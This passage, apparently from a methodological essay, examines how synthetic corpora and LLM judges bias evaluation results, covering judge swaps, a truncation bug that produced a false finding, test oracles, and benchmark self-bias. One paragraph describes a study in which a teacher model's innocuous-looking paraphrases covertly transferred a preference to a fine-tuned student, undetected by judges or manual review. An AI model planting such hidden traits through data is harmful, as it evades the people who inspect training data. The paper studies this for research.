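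That conclusion doesn't apply to another of Li's results. He also wrote 60 scenarios to test whether a system would warn its user unprompted, for example that a new prescription conflicts with an old allergy. His system caught all 40 problems in the standard set and 17 of 20 in a harder one. The re-grading didn't cover these scenarios, and re-grading them couldn't have shown whether they happened to suit a system that turns such conflicts into explicit rules.

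Agreement on rankings is also a weak test of a judge. Li's systems scored between 23% and 86%, so only a very erratic judge would reorder most of them. Strozzi's lifts are much smaller, and a judge can change one of them by half without changing any ranking.

### Why corpus-stage bias cancels out

A little algebra shows what a second judge can't reach. Write L(G,J) for the lift that a study reports when generator G writes the corpus and judge J grades the answers. Leaving sampling noise aside, it has four parts:

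L(G,J) = L* + b(G) + b(J) + b(G,J)

L* is the true lift, the result the study would get if its tasks, procedures and traces fairly represented everything the conclusion covers and every verdict were correct. The term b(G) is corpus-stage bias, the error that remains on G's corpus even with perfect grading, b(J) is the error judge J would make on any generator's corpus, and b(G,J) is the extra error from pairing generator G with judge J.

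Now keep the corpus, replace judge J₁ with judge J₂, and subtract:

L(G,J₁) − L(G,J₂) = [b(J₁) − b(J₂)] + [b(G,J₁) − b(G,J₂)]

The subtraction cancels both L* and b(G). *The Judge Is Not Impartial* uses the same cancellation to measure judges, where answer quality would otherwise get in the way. Here it removes the quantity in dispute. For Strozzi's 4B student, the difference between the judges is 0.075 − 0.105 = −0.030. That figure measures how the judges' errors differ, and it would be the same whether b(G) were zero or 0.5.

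Adding more judges doesn't help separate L* from b(G). Each judge adds an equation, but the two terms appear in every equation only as a sum, so subtracting any number *c* from L* and adding it to b(G) leaves all the equations true. If the judges' errors average out to zero, the mean result of a very large panel will approach L* + b(G), but we can't tell from the grades how much of that total is a real effect and how much comes from a biased corpus.

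The subtraction also hides any error the judges share. If both overstate the lift by 0.02, the difference between their results is zero, just as it would be if neither made an error.

### Two worlds with the same results

Suppose that tasks about logical fallacies come in two kinds. In a tidy task, the passage contains one clear fallacy and the steps of the procedure lead straight to it. In an untidy task, the speaker mixes two fallacies, or the argument seems bad but is sound. Only one task in five is tidy in ordinary use, but the generator writes only tidy ones. Suppose also that both judges are always right, so that grading errors play no part.

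In World A, fine-tuning makes the student better at using procedures on every kind of task. In World B, the student has learned to follow a procedure only when the task is laid out to suit that procedure.

| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Lift on tidy tasks | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Lift on untidy tasks | 0.075 | 0 |
| **True lift, with one tidy task in five** | **0.075** | **0.015** |
| **Corpus-stage bias** | **0** | **0.060** |
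| Passes before training, without / with procedure | 160 / 160 | 160 / 160 |
| Passes after training, without / with procedure | 170 / 185 | 170 / 185 |
| Lift reported by the first judge | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Lift reported by the second judge | 0.075 | 0.075 |
| Agreement between the judges | 100% | 100% |

The true lift in World B is 0.2 × 0.075 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.015, a fifth of the reported lift. On a fair set of 200 tasks, that would be three extra passes instead of 15.

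Researchers see only the last five rows, which are the same in both worlds. The student's answers could match word for word, since the student is never given an untidy task. No judge, human or machine, could use those answers to tell the two worlds apart, and no statistic calculated from the verdicts could distinguish them either.

A larger sample would make matters worse in one respect. If the generator wrote 20,000 more tidy tasks, the confidence interval would narrow around 0.075 in both worlds, and in World B it would exclude the correct value. Repeated training runs on the same corpus would have a similar effect.

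Every verdict in World B is correct. The study's error is generalizing from tidy tasks to the skill as a whole.

### What "unbounded" means for a lift

A bias in a pass rate can't be infinite, so Strozzi's phrase "structurally unbounded" sounds more alarming than it is. Pass rates run from 0 to 1, so a procedure effect must lie between −1 and +1, and a lift between −2 and +2. If a study reports a lift of 0.075, the true lift could in principle be anywhere in that range, and b(G) would be the difference between the reported and true lifts.

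Most of that range is implausible. A reader may reasonably reject a corpus bias of 0.5 as absurd, for example, based on knowledge of the tasks and of how models learn, but the second judge's verdicts provide no further evidence against it.

Some knowledge of how well the corpus covers the skill would narrow the range. Suppose that 90% of real tasks resemble the generator's and that the lift on those is 0.075. The remaining 10% are unlike anything in the corpus, so the lift on them could still be anything from −2 to +2. The true lift must then lie between:

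0.9 × 0.075 − 0.1 × 2 = −0.1325

and

0.9 × 0.075 + 0.1 × 2 = +0.2675

These are worst cases, and the real uncertainty is surely smaller. Even so, 90% coverage doesn't by itself prove that the lift is positive, though results on some of the missing tasks would.

### Which biases the Δ-lift removes

The Δ-lift gives more protection than a plain pass rate, because it compares four of them: with and without the procedure, before and after training. Anything that raises all four equally drops out, and so do some effects that raise only two:

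| What the generator contributes | Pass rates it raises | Effect on the Δ-lift |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | All four | None |
| Habits that help the trained student on any of the generator's tasks | Both after training | None |
| Procedures that fit the tasks unusually well | Both with the procedure | None |
| Practice at applying this generator's procedures to this generator's tasks | Only after training, with the procedure | The full amount |

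So a critic of Strozzi's study can't just say that Opus wrote easy questions. Even the close match between Opus's procedures and Opus's tasks doesn't change the measured difference between the trained and untrained students if it helps both equally.

The trained student has practised on 353 such pairs and may have become good at that exercise. If this skill raises its pass rate by 0.06 only when the procedure is present, the lift also rises by 0.06. Statisticians call this an interaction, here between the generator, the training and the procedure, and World B is an example.

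The cancellation can also fail because a pass rate can't go above 1. Suppose a student passes 0.80 of the tasks in both conditions before training, and after training passes 0.90 without the procedure and 0.975 with it. The lift is 0.075. If easier tasks raised each of the other rates by 0.05, the 0.975 could rise only to 1.00, and the lift would shrink to 0.05. Easy tasks can therefore hide part of a real effect. Strozzi's trained 4B student passed 0.985 with the procedure, so its rate could have risen by at most 0.015.

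Corpus-stage bias can therefore either inflate or shrink a result. An outsider who suspects that a generator has inflated a result should also consider whether its easy tasks have shrunk the result.

### What a judge swap can reveal about overlap

If Opus were equally generous to every answer, all four pass rates would rise by the same amount and the lift would not change, so self-preference affects the lift only if it is stronger for some answers than for others. The most likely case is that the judge favours trained students with a procedure in their prompt, because their answers look most like its own work. Preference leakage, the tendency of judges to favour students trained on text the judges wrote, could produce this pattern.

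That kind of error is part of b(G,J), and changing the judge can expose it. Suppose Opus adds 0.03 to the lift on its own corpus because it passes half-finished answers that follow its own format. With an outside judge that ignores the format, the measured lift would be 0.03 lower. This is the strongest argument for cross-family re-judging, which is worth doing even though it can't detect b(G).

A difference between two judges doesn't identify its own cause, however. It may come from b(G,J), or from some quirk that affects the judge's grading of any corpus. To separate the two, researchers need grades from both judges on at least two generators' material:

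[L(G₁,J₁) − L(G₁,J₂)] − [L(G₂,J₁) − L(G₂,J₂)]

The general errors b(J₁) and b(J₂) cancel here, leaving only the errors tied to particular pairs. Zhu and colleagues had enough judges and models to see errors of this kind, although their models wrote the answers, not the test. On MindEval, a test of mental health support scored from 1 to 5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave all four other models lower scores than the panel's average and gave itself a score 0.41 points above it. General strictness would have lowered Claude's own score too.

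A judge swap can also miss part of b(G,J). If two judges favor the generator's style equally, both will score it too high and the difference between their scores will be small. Judges from different families are less likely to share this weakness, but the algebra does not rule it out.

### When both judges see the same stored answer

In many studies, the judge receives the stored answer along with the student's. This makes grading easier and more consistent, but any mistake in the stored answer reaches every judge.

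Suppose ten of 200 stored answers are wrong. Before training, the student reproduces one of the wrong answers, both with and without the procedure. After training on traces that contain the same faulty reasoning, it reproduces two without the procedure and six with it. Any judge that follows the answer key will pass these wrong answers and fail correct ones. The ten tasks therefore add (6 − 2) − (1 − 1) = 4 passes to the comparison, or 0.020 to the lift, though on these tasks the student has only become better at repeating the generator's mistakes.

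The two judges may agree on all of these answers. In PULSE, the GPT and Claude judges also compared each project summary with the same reference text, so their similar rankings are evidence about the comparison but not about the reference.

Withholding the stored answer from one judge would help in some cases, because that judge would have to solve the problem itself and might reach a different answer. Any disagreement would need investigation, since either answer could be wrong. The method would not help in World B, where the stored answers are all correct.

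### The same limit in a panel of judges

Zhu and colleagues reach the limit by a different route, in a formal model of where benchmark scores come from. They write the score that a judge gives to one answer as a sum:

X = μ + α + β + γ + ε

For a given model, μ is the average score the whole panel of judges would give it without random noise. The term α accounts for differences in difficulty between test questions, which the researchers call scenarios, and β accounts for variation between attempts at the same question. The judge's offset, γ, is how far that judge tends to grade above or below the panel's average. The term ε is whatever is left over.

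By definition, the offsets of all the judges on the panel add up to zero. If *K* judges come at random from a panel of *N*, the choice of judges adds this much variance to the final score:

(σ²/*K*) × (*N* − *K*) / (*N* − 1)

Here σ² measures how widely the judges' offsets are spread. For Qwen 2.5 7B on MT-Bench it was 0.947. With one judge out of five, the standard deviation from this source alone is √0.947, or about 0.97 points on a ten-point scale. It falls to about 0.60 with two judges and is exactly zero with all five.

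Adding questions wouldn't reduce the error from a single judge, because the formula includes the number of judges, *K*, but not the number of questions. Zhu and colleagues found that judge offsets made up more than 94% of the variance in MT-Bench scores when one judge graded one answer to each question. They propose rotating through a panel of judges, with one grading the first answer, another the next, and so on. This takes no more grades than using one judge throughout. With five grades per question, rotation cut the share of simulated evaluations with the wrong winner from 51% to 20%. Having all five judges grade every answer gave 27%, because the same number of grades then covered fewer answers.

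In these comparisons, "wrong" means different from the full panel. Suppose all five judges give one model an extra half point because its answers sound confident. The model's μ rises by half a point, but every γ stays the same, because γ measures only the distance from the panel's average, which has risen by the same amount. The variance formula still returns zero when all five take part. The shared error is now part of the quantity the method is meant to estimate. Zhu and colleagues state this and warn that the panel's average is no substitute for the truth.

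The author of the questions can shift μ in the same way. The term α describes how much scores vary among the questions in the dataset, so it helps predict scores on another sample of the same sort of question. It doesn't show whether someone else would have written a different sort.

MindEval shows how misleading a small α can be. Each of its 50 scenarios simulates a ten-turn therapy session with a synthetic patient. The patient profiles differ, but every scenario tests the same qualities, so scores vary little between scenarios. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the scenarios contribute a standard error of only about 0.01 points, compared with 0.07 on the more varied MT-Bench. The error is smaller because the scenarios resemble each other, and a less varied test would have made it smaller still. The error does not measure whether the scenarios resemble real therapy sessions.

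Zhu and colleagues describe checking the panel against human or expert judgments as complementary work. Such a check could correct μ for grading errors, but the experts would still be grading only the therapy sessions that MindEval simulates.

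## A faulty corpus that passed the statistical checks

Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, describes how a mistake in his own corpus produced a large, convincing and false result. He was measuring how well model judges tell a true answer from a made-up one, in Turkish and in English. His corpus was the set of answer pairs he gave the judges, and the study had no student model to fine-tune.

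For each Turkish item, a generator received up to 80 words of Wikipedia text and wrote two answers to a question about it, one faithful to the text and one contradicting it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the first set. Three models from different companies (DeepSeek-V4-Flash itself, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GLM-5.2) then had to pick the faithful answer. For English, Ballı took existing pairs from *HaluEval* (2023), a public benchmark.

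A judge only had to reply with one letter, so Ballı's code limited replies to five tokens. DeepSeek's Turkish answers went through the same function, so they stopped after about two words. Most consisted of a phrase like "Of course" and the start of another word.

### How each check strengthened the result

GLM scored about 0.64 on the Turkish items, compared with 0.96 in English. Ballı read the 32-point drop as a sign that GLM was weak in Turkish. Gemini scored 0.99 and DeepSeek 0.85 on the same items. This order matched his separate measurements of the models' Turkish ability.

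He had first seen the drop with 50 items, on which GLM scored 0.54. With 500 items the drop was still there, and the 95% interval for GLM's score narrowed to 0.60–0.68. But the extra items came from the same faulty process, so they only made his measurement of the fault more precise.

Ballı then looked for a cause and ruled out tokenization, because GLM split Turkish words into fewer tokens than the other two judges did. The developer's technical reports suggested that GLM was trained on little text outside Chinese and English, which fitted his theory.

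To find out whether the language or the generator was responsible, Ballı had Gemini write a second Turkish set and kept the judges and the task the same. Gemini's code had no five-token limit. GLM scored 0.61 on a set of 200 DeepSeek items and 1.00 on Gemini's. He concluded that GLM had particular trouble with DeepSeek's writing, and made this his main finding.

He even measured the length of the wrong answers and found that DeepSeek's averaged about two words and Gemini's about 45. This difference was the decisive clue that the corpus was faulty, but he made it part of his theory, arguing that very short answers carry little information and so cause the most trouble for the judge with the weakest Turkish.

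### What twenty items showed

Ballı finally read about twenty of DeepSeek's items and found no well-formed wrong answer among them. He reports that 81.0% began with a cut-off conversational phrase, 12.2% repeated the "true" answer word for word, and 6.8% were other fragments. These percentages probably come from the scripted audit he also ran, because they correspond exactly to 405, 61 and 34 items out of 500. A sample of twenty couldn't produce them, since each item would count for 5%.

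He gave the generator its own limit of 300 tokens, told it to leave out conversational openings, and ran the DeepSeek pipeline again:

| DeepSeek's Turkish items | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Valid wrong answers | 0% | 98.8% |
| Average length of wrong answers | 2.1 words | 20.0 words |
| GLM's selection accuracy | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek's accuracy on its own items | 0.88 | 1.00 |
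| Accuracy of a majority vote of the three judges | 0.962 | 1.00 |

GLM's perfect score comes from only 80 items, so its true accuracy could be as low as about 0.96, which is still well above 0.61. Ballı also uses "selection accuracy" in two senses. His methods section defines selection as how often a judge makes the same choice when the labels change from A and B to 1 and 2, but in his results he uses it to mean how often the judge is right. The deficit disappeared under either definition once the items were sound.

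Another of Ballı's results, on whether judges prefer an answer with a bullet point in front of it, changed but did not disappear. DeepSeek chose the bulleted version 43% of the time when the Turkish answers were one or two words long, but 81% of the time when they had at least 16 words. GLM's preference for bullets fell from 89% to 65%, and Gemini almost never chose them at either length. The results on short answers therefore had the wrong direction for DeepSeek and the wrong size for GLM. However, the long answers came from Gemini's set, so they differed from the short ones in author as well as length.

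### What the swap of generators established

The swap was more informative than Ballı suggests by counting it among the checks that failed. The gap between 0.61 and 1.00 correctly showed that GLM's score depended on who wrote the items. Re-grading DeepSeek's items couldn't have shown this, because every judge would have received the same damaged text.

The swap didn't show why the result depended on which model wrote the items. GLM might have struggled with DeepSeek's style, DeepSeek might have written subtler falsehoods, or one set might have been broken. Ballı could have settled the question by reading the two sets side by side. Someone still has to read the items to interpret the result of a generator swap, even when the swap is planned from the start.

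A panel of judges would have made the fault harder to notice. The majority vote scored 0.962 on items with no valid wrong answers, so a researcher who reported only that figure would have had little reason to look further. All three judges had processed the damaged pairs, but they were prompted to answer with a letter and had no way to report a broken pair.

The fault was a programming error unrelated to DeepSeek's preferences. It is good evidence of what the usual checks can miss, but no evidence of how often a generator's habits bias a corpus.

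Ballı also claims that no aggregate statistic could have exposed the fault, which is too strong. Statistics about the verdicts didn't expose it, but the average length of the answers nearly did. An automatic check was also available. According to DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* documentation, each response includes a "finish reason", which is "length" when the token limit cut the answer off. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) recommends checking the share of cut-off answers before trusting a low score.

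*Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026) reports the same problem. Token limits cut off 65% of the answers on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 57% on MedQA, a medical test. The judge typically gave these partial answers low scores, which made the questions look harder than they were.

Even verdict totals can expose a fault if they are impossible. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), a first run counted 190 correct answers and no incorrect ones from a small model on trivia questions. The researchers had already read some wrong answers, so they knew the zero couldn't be right. Their program had searched each verdict for "CORRECT" and found it inside "INCORRECT", so it counted wrong answers as correct.

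### The test oracle problem

Ballı explains the difficulty with an idea from software testing. A test oracle is a procedure that decides whether a program's output is correct. If the program squares numbers, the oracle can multiply the input by itself and compare the results. The test oracle problem is that many programs have no such procedure, or only one that takes a lot of resources.

Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, survey what testers can do instead. One option, metamorphic testing, checks a known relation between outputs. A tester who doesn't know the sine of 1.2 can still check that the program returns the same value for π − 1.2. If testers have no relation to use, a person has to inspect the output.

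A fixed edit supplies a relation of this kind. For example, if the true answer is "The bridge opened in 1973" and the edit adds ten to the first number, a program can repeat the edit and confirm that the stored wrong answer contains 1983. If a model instead writes freely that the bridge "opened late because of floods", a program has no rule to repeat, and someone has to understand the sentence to decide whether it is false or even complete.

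*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) tests judges in four languages by making fixed edits to answers. The program changes numbers, shuffles or drops sentences, deletes names, or pads an answer with repetition, and the judge should prefer the original. KC describes the edits as working in any language, but the one that deletes names looks for capitalised words, and Hindi and Arabic have no capital letters. Unless the program has another way to find names, that edit may leave some answers unchanged. Comparing the texts before and after the edit would show whether it does.

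Ballı ran a small control test of such a comparison. He took 50 Turkish sentences that contained numbers and had a program change the first number in each, except in some sentences that it skipped at random, which came to 20. A second program compared each original with its supposedly wrong version and correctly classified all 50 as changed or unchanged, without a model or a human reader.

That result was almost guaranteed, since the test only checked whether two texts were identical. The same check would have caught the 12.2% of DeepSeek's wrong answers that repeated the true one, even though a model wrote them. It would have missed the other faulty answers, because an answer can differ from the true one and still be useless. The advantage of a fixed edit is that a program can check the whole result against a known rule.

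Fixed edits can sound unnatural, and they cover only the errors their author thought of. KC acknowledges that his edits don't include subtle factual errors or fluent inventions, the errors a judge most needs to catch.

Ballı's English items had no such check either, because ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's false answers. *Chainpoll* (2023) found that the false answers in HaluEval's question-answering set averaged 66 characters and the true ones 14. About 90% of the true answers were under 25 characters, compared with 5% of the false ones. Labelling every answer under 25 characters true and the rest false would therefore be right 92.5% of the time on an even mix of true and false answers. This difference in length may partly explain GLM's English score of 0.96, the baseline for the 32-point drop. Ballı admits that he never read through the English items.

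### How many items to read

Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 items from every combination of generator, language and prompt before calculating any results. His reasoning starts from the share of faulty items, *p*. The chance that one randomly chosen item is sound is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* items are all sound is about (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To see at least one faulty item with probability *C*, a reader needs:

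*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*)

If 30% of the items are faulty and the reader wants a 99% chance of seeing one, this gives ln(0.01) / ln(0.70) = 12.9, or 13 items. The number rises quickly as faults become rarer:

| Share of items that are faulty | Items to read for a 99% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7 |
| 30% | 13 |
| 20% | 21 |
| 10% | 44 |
| 1% | 459 |

Every DeepSeek item was faulty, so Ballı needed to read only one to find a fault. Established tests usually have lower fault rates. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) used a version of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, in which human reviewers had marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid. At that rate, someone who reads 20 questions has about a 16% chance of seeing no faults, and would need to read about 50 to have a 99% chance of seeing at least one.

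Checking a small effect requires even more reading. The smallest lift in Strozzi's study, as graded by Opus, was eight tasks out of 200. If eight of the 200 test tasks were faulty, a person who read 20 at random would miss all eight about 42% of the time.

A clean sample can also lead a researcher to stop too soon. In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?* (2025), Gill, Ravichander and Marasović refined a prompt for writing reading-comprehension questions until all 16 questions in a sample were valid. In a sample of about 100, only 88.7% were valid.

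Statistics can identify the most suspicious items for people to read. Truong and colleagues flagged questions where models' results didn't fit the pattern of the rest of the test, such as those that strong models failed and weak ones passed. Across nine benchmarks, experts confirmed flaws in up to 84% of the flagged questions. This wouldn't have helped Ballı much, because the method flags items that differ from the rest, and all of his were broken.

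Another model could do the first reading cheaply, and it would probably notice two-word answers if the prompt asked about them. It might miss subtler faults. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a review of research on models as software testers, warns that a model relying only on its own knowledge can be wrong without any sign of it.

The formula also assumes that readers can recognise a fault when they see one, which isn't always true. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) told one copy of GPT-4.1 nano to love dolphins and had it paraphrase sentences unrelated to animals. They then fine-tuned a second copy on the paraphrases. This second copy named dolphins as its favourite animal 19 percentage points more often than a copy trained on neutral paraphrases. Yet a second judge rejected only about 2% of the paraphrases, and manual inspection found no systematic change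 in meaning.

This is an extreme case and may not apply to most corpora. The teacher and the student were the same model, and only two of the five animals tested showed a strong effect. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) studied similar transfer through lists of numbers in open models. The transfer disappeared when they trained all of a model's parameters, and usually weakened when the test prompt differed from the training prompt.

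A more ordinary mistake for a reader is to misjudge difficulty. Gill and colleagues asked researchers to compare human-written questions and edited passages with GPT-4 Turbo's versions, and the researchers often preferred the model's. But in a later test using DROP, which tests reasoning about quantities in a text, all five models scored at least 16 points higher on the generated questions than on the human-written ones. Someone reading the generated questions one at a time could find every one valid and still not notice that the hard ones were missing.

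## When the model writes the test tasks

The generated DROP questions were easier for every model that Gill and colleagues tested, so every model's score rose. A test can also be easier for the model that wrote it than for other models. Benchmark self-bias is a model's tendency to score higher on tests it wrote than on comparable tests by others. It can put the wrong model at the top of a ranking even when every judge follows the answer key perfectly.

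This bias can arise in three ways. First, the model may write more questions on topics it handles well. If it is good at equations and bad at inequalities, for example, it may fill an algebra test with equations. Second, a model may interpret a question more easily when the wording resembles its own. Third, a model that makes a mistake when writing the answer key will often make the same mistake when taking the test, so its wrong answer will match the key and count as correct.

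### A wrong answer that only the writer gets "right"

Suppose a model writes this test question: "A shop raises the price of a $100 coat by 20%, then cuts the new price by 20%. What does the coat cost now?" The correct answer is 100 × 1.2 × 0.8 = $96, but the model wrongly cancels the two changes and stores $100 as the reference answer.

When the same model takes the test, it assumes this again, answers $100 and passes. A rival that answers $96 fails. Now suppose that the test has ten questions and that two of them have wrong stored answers of this kind:

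| | Writer | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 8 | 10 |
| Passes according to the stored answers | 10 | 8 |

Each wrong stored answer adds a point to the writer's score and subtracts one from the rival's, so two such answers turn a two-point deficit for the writer into a two-point lead.

The effect depends on the writer repeating its mistakes. A proof in Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SILENCER*, shows why this favours writers in general. Let pᵢ(*y*) be the probability that model *i* gives answer *y* to a question. If the model both writes the key and takes the test, its two answers match with probability Σ pᵢ(*y*)², summed over the possible answers. Take the average of this over *T* models, and subtract the average match over all pairs of key-writer and test-taker. The result is:

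(1 / 2*T*²) Σᵢ Σⱼ Σ_y [pᵢ(*y*) − pⱼ(*y*)]²

A sum of squares can't be negative, so models on average score at least as well against their own keys as they do across all pairings of key and test-taker. For example, if one model answers "yes" to a yes-or-no question 90% of the time and another does so 30% of the time, they pass 70% of the time on average against their own keys and 52% of the time over all four pairings.

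The formula doesn't include the correct answer, so if every model makes the same mistake, the difference is zero even though the key is wrong. The result also holds only for the average. For example, a model that answers "yes" 60% of the time matches its own key on 52% of attempts, but it would match the key of a model that always answers "yes" on 60%.

### Silencer's measurement

To measure self-bias in practice, Yuan and colleagues needed a way to compare tests of different difficulty. They divide a model's score by the average score of a group of reference models on the same test:

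relative score = model's score / average score of the reference models

self-bias = relative score on the model's own test − relative score on a human-made test

For example, a model might score 66% on its own test, where the reference models average 60%. On a human-made test, the model's score and the reference average might both be 50%. The model's relative scores are then 1.10 and 1.00, so its self-bias is 0.10.

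Seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, each wrote one test in mathematics and one in language understanding. The human-made tests for comparison were MATH and MMLU-Pro. The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding.

The human-made tests were an imperfect baseline. A statistical check suggested that two of the seven models had seen material from MATH in training, and four had seen material from MMLU-Pro. This exposure raises a model's score on the human-made test, which makes its self-bias look too small and the other models' self-bias look too large.

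This affects the individual figures but not the averages. The same seven models served as the reference group, so their relative scores on any test must average exactly 1. The human-made test therefore does not affect the average, and 0.103 means that, on average, a model scored about 10% above the group on its own test.

But dividing by the group's average doesn't fully remove the effect of differences in difficulty. Suppose a strong model scores 90% on easy tests and 60% on hard ones, while a weak model scores 80% and 40%. Neither does better on a test because it wrote it. If the strong model writes a hard test and the weak model an easy one, their relative scores on their own tests are 0.60 / 0.50 = 1.20 and 0.80 / 0.85 = 0.94. These average 1.07, so the formula gives a self-bias of 0.07 even though there is none.

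Some of the 0.103 could come from this, if the stronger models wrote the harder tests. Most of it probably doesn't, because the largest component appeared on questions people wrote.

### The shares of coverage, style and wrong answers

Yuan and colleagues measured each route separately by changing one part of the test at a time:

| Route | Questions | Wording | Stored answers | Bias in mathematics | Bias in language understanding |
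|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Human | The tested model's | Human | 0.021 | 0.006 |
| Coverage | The tested model's | o3-mini's | o3-mini's | 0.025 | 0.008 |
| Wrong answers | Human | Human | The tested model's | 0.092 | 0.055 |

In mathematics, wrong answers made up 67% of the total for the three components, coverage 18% and style 15%. In language understanding, the shares were 80%, 11% and 9%.

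Those percentages are shares of the sum of the three components. That sum is larger than the total bias (0.137 against 0.103 in mathematics, and 0.068 against 0.058 in language understanding), so the components overlap. One likely reason is that a model that writes questions mostly about what it does well also makes fewer mistakes in the answer key. Those mistakes would then add less bias on its own questions than on the human-written questions used to measure their effect.

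The coverage figures are the least certain. Measuring coverage properly would require people to rewrite and answer the questions from all seven models. That was impractical, so OpenAI's o3-mini did this instead. Two of the seven models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, also come from OpenAI. If o3-mini shares some of their mistakes, part of their measured coverage bias is actually wrong-answer bias.

o3-mini graded 87.7% of the stored mathematics answers as correct, ranging from 81.9% for Qwen-Plus to 92.7% for QwQ-32B. The seven models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current models would make far fewer mistakes on school and competition mathematics. But the share of wrong answers in a new test also depends on how close the questions are to the limit of what the generator can solve.

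### Self-bias without an answer key

Xu and colleagues, most of them at Google, studied translation and graded it without stored answers, so wrong stored answers could not cause bias, but coverage and style still could. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, all frontier models at the time. Each model wrote 200 texts for each of six language directions, all three translated every text, and the model that wrote the texts graded the translations. The languages were mostly ones with little training data, such as Bemba, spoken in Zambia, and Aymara, from the Andes.

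For each text, they turned the grades into a ranking of the three translators, with 1 as the best. These are the average ranks for translation into English from Bemba, Aymara, Kurdish and Luo:

| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT-4.1's test | Claude's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | **1.222** | 1.509 | 1.457 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.525 | **1.222** | 1.506 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 1.564 | 1.782 | **1.123** |

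Each model came first on its own test. To put a number on the effect, Xu and colleagues subtract the average rank a model gets from the others from the rank it gets on its own test:

self-bias = rank on own test − average rank on the other models' tests

For Gemini this is 1.222 − (1.509 + 1.457)/2 = −0.261. A negative number means the model ranks itself better than the others rank it. The figure is −0.294 for GPT-4.1 and −0.550 for Claude.

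The formula somewhat exaggerates self-bias because only three models compete. When GPT-4.1's test raises GPT-4.1's rank, it tends to lower Gemini's. That worsens Gemini's average rank from the other models, which makes Gemini's self-bias look larger. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they measure each model's preference relative to its peers, whose own rankings may be biased.

Because the models both wrote and graded these tests, the researchers then replaced the grader with MetricX-QE, a program trained to score translations. Google developed it too, but it's separate from the three models. What remains is bias from writing the test:

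| | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes and grades | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |
| Model only writes | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Share that remains | 48% | 81% | 17% |

This is about as close as anyone has come to measuring how much bias remains after a change of judge. Changing the judge removed most of the bias on Claude's test, but most of it remained on GPT-4.1's. Whether a second judge seems to solve the problem therefore depends on which model's test is re-graded.

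### Where the writer's advantage came from

Part of the advantage arose because, when asked for a text together with its translation, a model tended to write something it could translate. Gemini's error score on its own Bemba texts was 8.49 when it wrote only the text and 2.73 when it wrote both (lower is better). The change was much smaller for GPT-4.1, from 5.33 to 4.76, and for Claude, from 4.07 to 3.89. All three models still showed self-bias when they wrote only the text.

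Xu and colleagues attribute the rest to repetitive writing. The prompts asked for varied topics, lengths and styles, but each model's texts in Bemba and Aymara still resembled one another more than they resembled the other models' texts. Gemini's texts broke down into repetition 22.3% of the time. One Aymara passage about mobile phones repeats the same word dozens of times, and Gemini's translation leaves the repetition out.

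They suggest that models handle their own broken texts better than other models do, but the evidence is thin. Gemini wrote 89 such texts. Based on the reported percentages, its translations kept the repetition in 77 of them, compared with 81 for GPT-4.1 and 84 for Claude. A difference of four to seven texts can't account for much of the bias.

A test of variety itself gives better evidence. From each model's 200 texts, they picked the 50 most alike, the 50 most varied and a random 50, and had MetricX-QE grade the translations. These are the averages for Bemba and Aymara:

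| Texts | Gemini | GPT-4.1 | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most alike | −0.240 | −0.296 | −0.205 |
| Random | −0.207 | −0.240 | −0.053 |
| Most varied | −0.170 | −0.195 | +0.045 |

Choosing varied texts reduced the bias for every model. Xu and colleagues describe the reduction as more modest for Claude, but Claude's reduction of 0.25 is the largest in these figures. About two-thirds of the bias remained for Gemini and GPT-4.1. When the models also did the grading, choosing varied texts still helped Gemini, whose bias shrank from −0.400 on the most similar texts to −0.250 on the most varied. It helped Claude less than before and made almost no difference for GPT-4.1.

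Strozzi's tasks are in English, so the results for languages the models know well are more relevant to his study. In a separate experiment, the models wrote prompts for a chatbot and graded the replies. With English prompts, the self-bias was −0.018 for Gemini and +0.005 for Claude. With Korean prompts, it was +0.068 and −0.038, and with Bemba prompts, it was −0.385 and −0.180.

Xu and colleagues conclude that self-bias is close to zero in English and Korean, but this is true of only two of their three models. GPT-4.1's self-bias was −0.205 in English and −0.208 in Korean, nearly the same as its −0.218 in Bemba.

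A measured bias can also be small because the test was too easy. For translation from Chinese to English, all the average grades were between 5.5 and 6 on a six-point scale. Each model still gave itself the highest grade, but the scores had little room to differ.

The bias also mattered less when the competitors were far apart in ability. The three frontier models largely agreed on how to rank three weaker open models, though GPT-4.1 ranked one of them, Qwen3-32B, differently.

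### A programming test written by DeepSeek models

By running code, Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025) removed much of the risk of wrong reference answers in *AutoCodeBench*, a set of 3,920 programming problems in 20 languages. DeepSeek-V3 first wrote a working program, based on real code, and some test inputs. The researchers ran the program on those inputs to get the correct outputs, and only then did DeepSeek-V3 write a problem that the program would solve.

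The stored outputs are therefore what the program produces, but the problem may describe something slightly different. Six professional annotators checked a sample in six languages and found 87.6% of the problems valid. The other 12.4% may still favour DeepSeek-V3, which wrote them. If a test checks for a requirement that the problem never states, a model that makes the same assumptions as DeepSeek-V3 is more likely to meet it.

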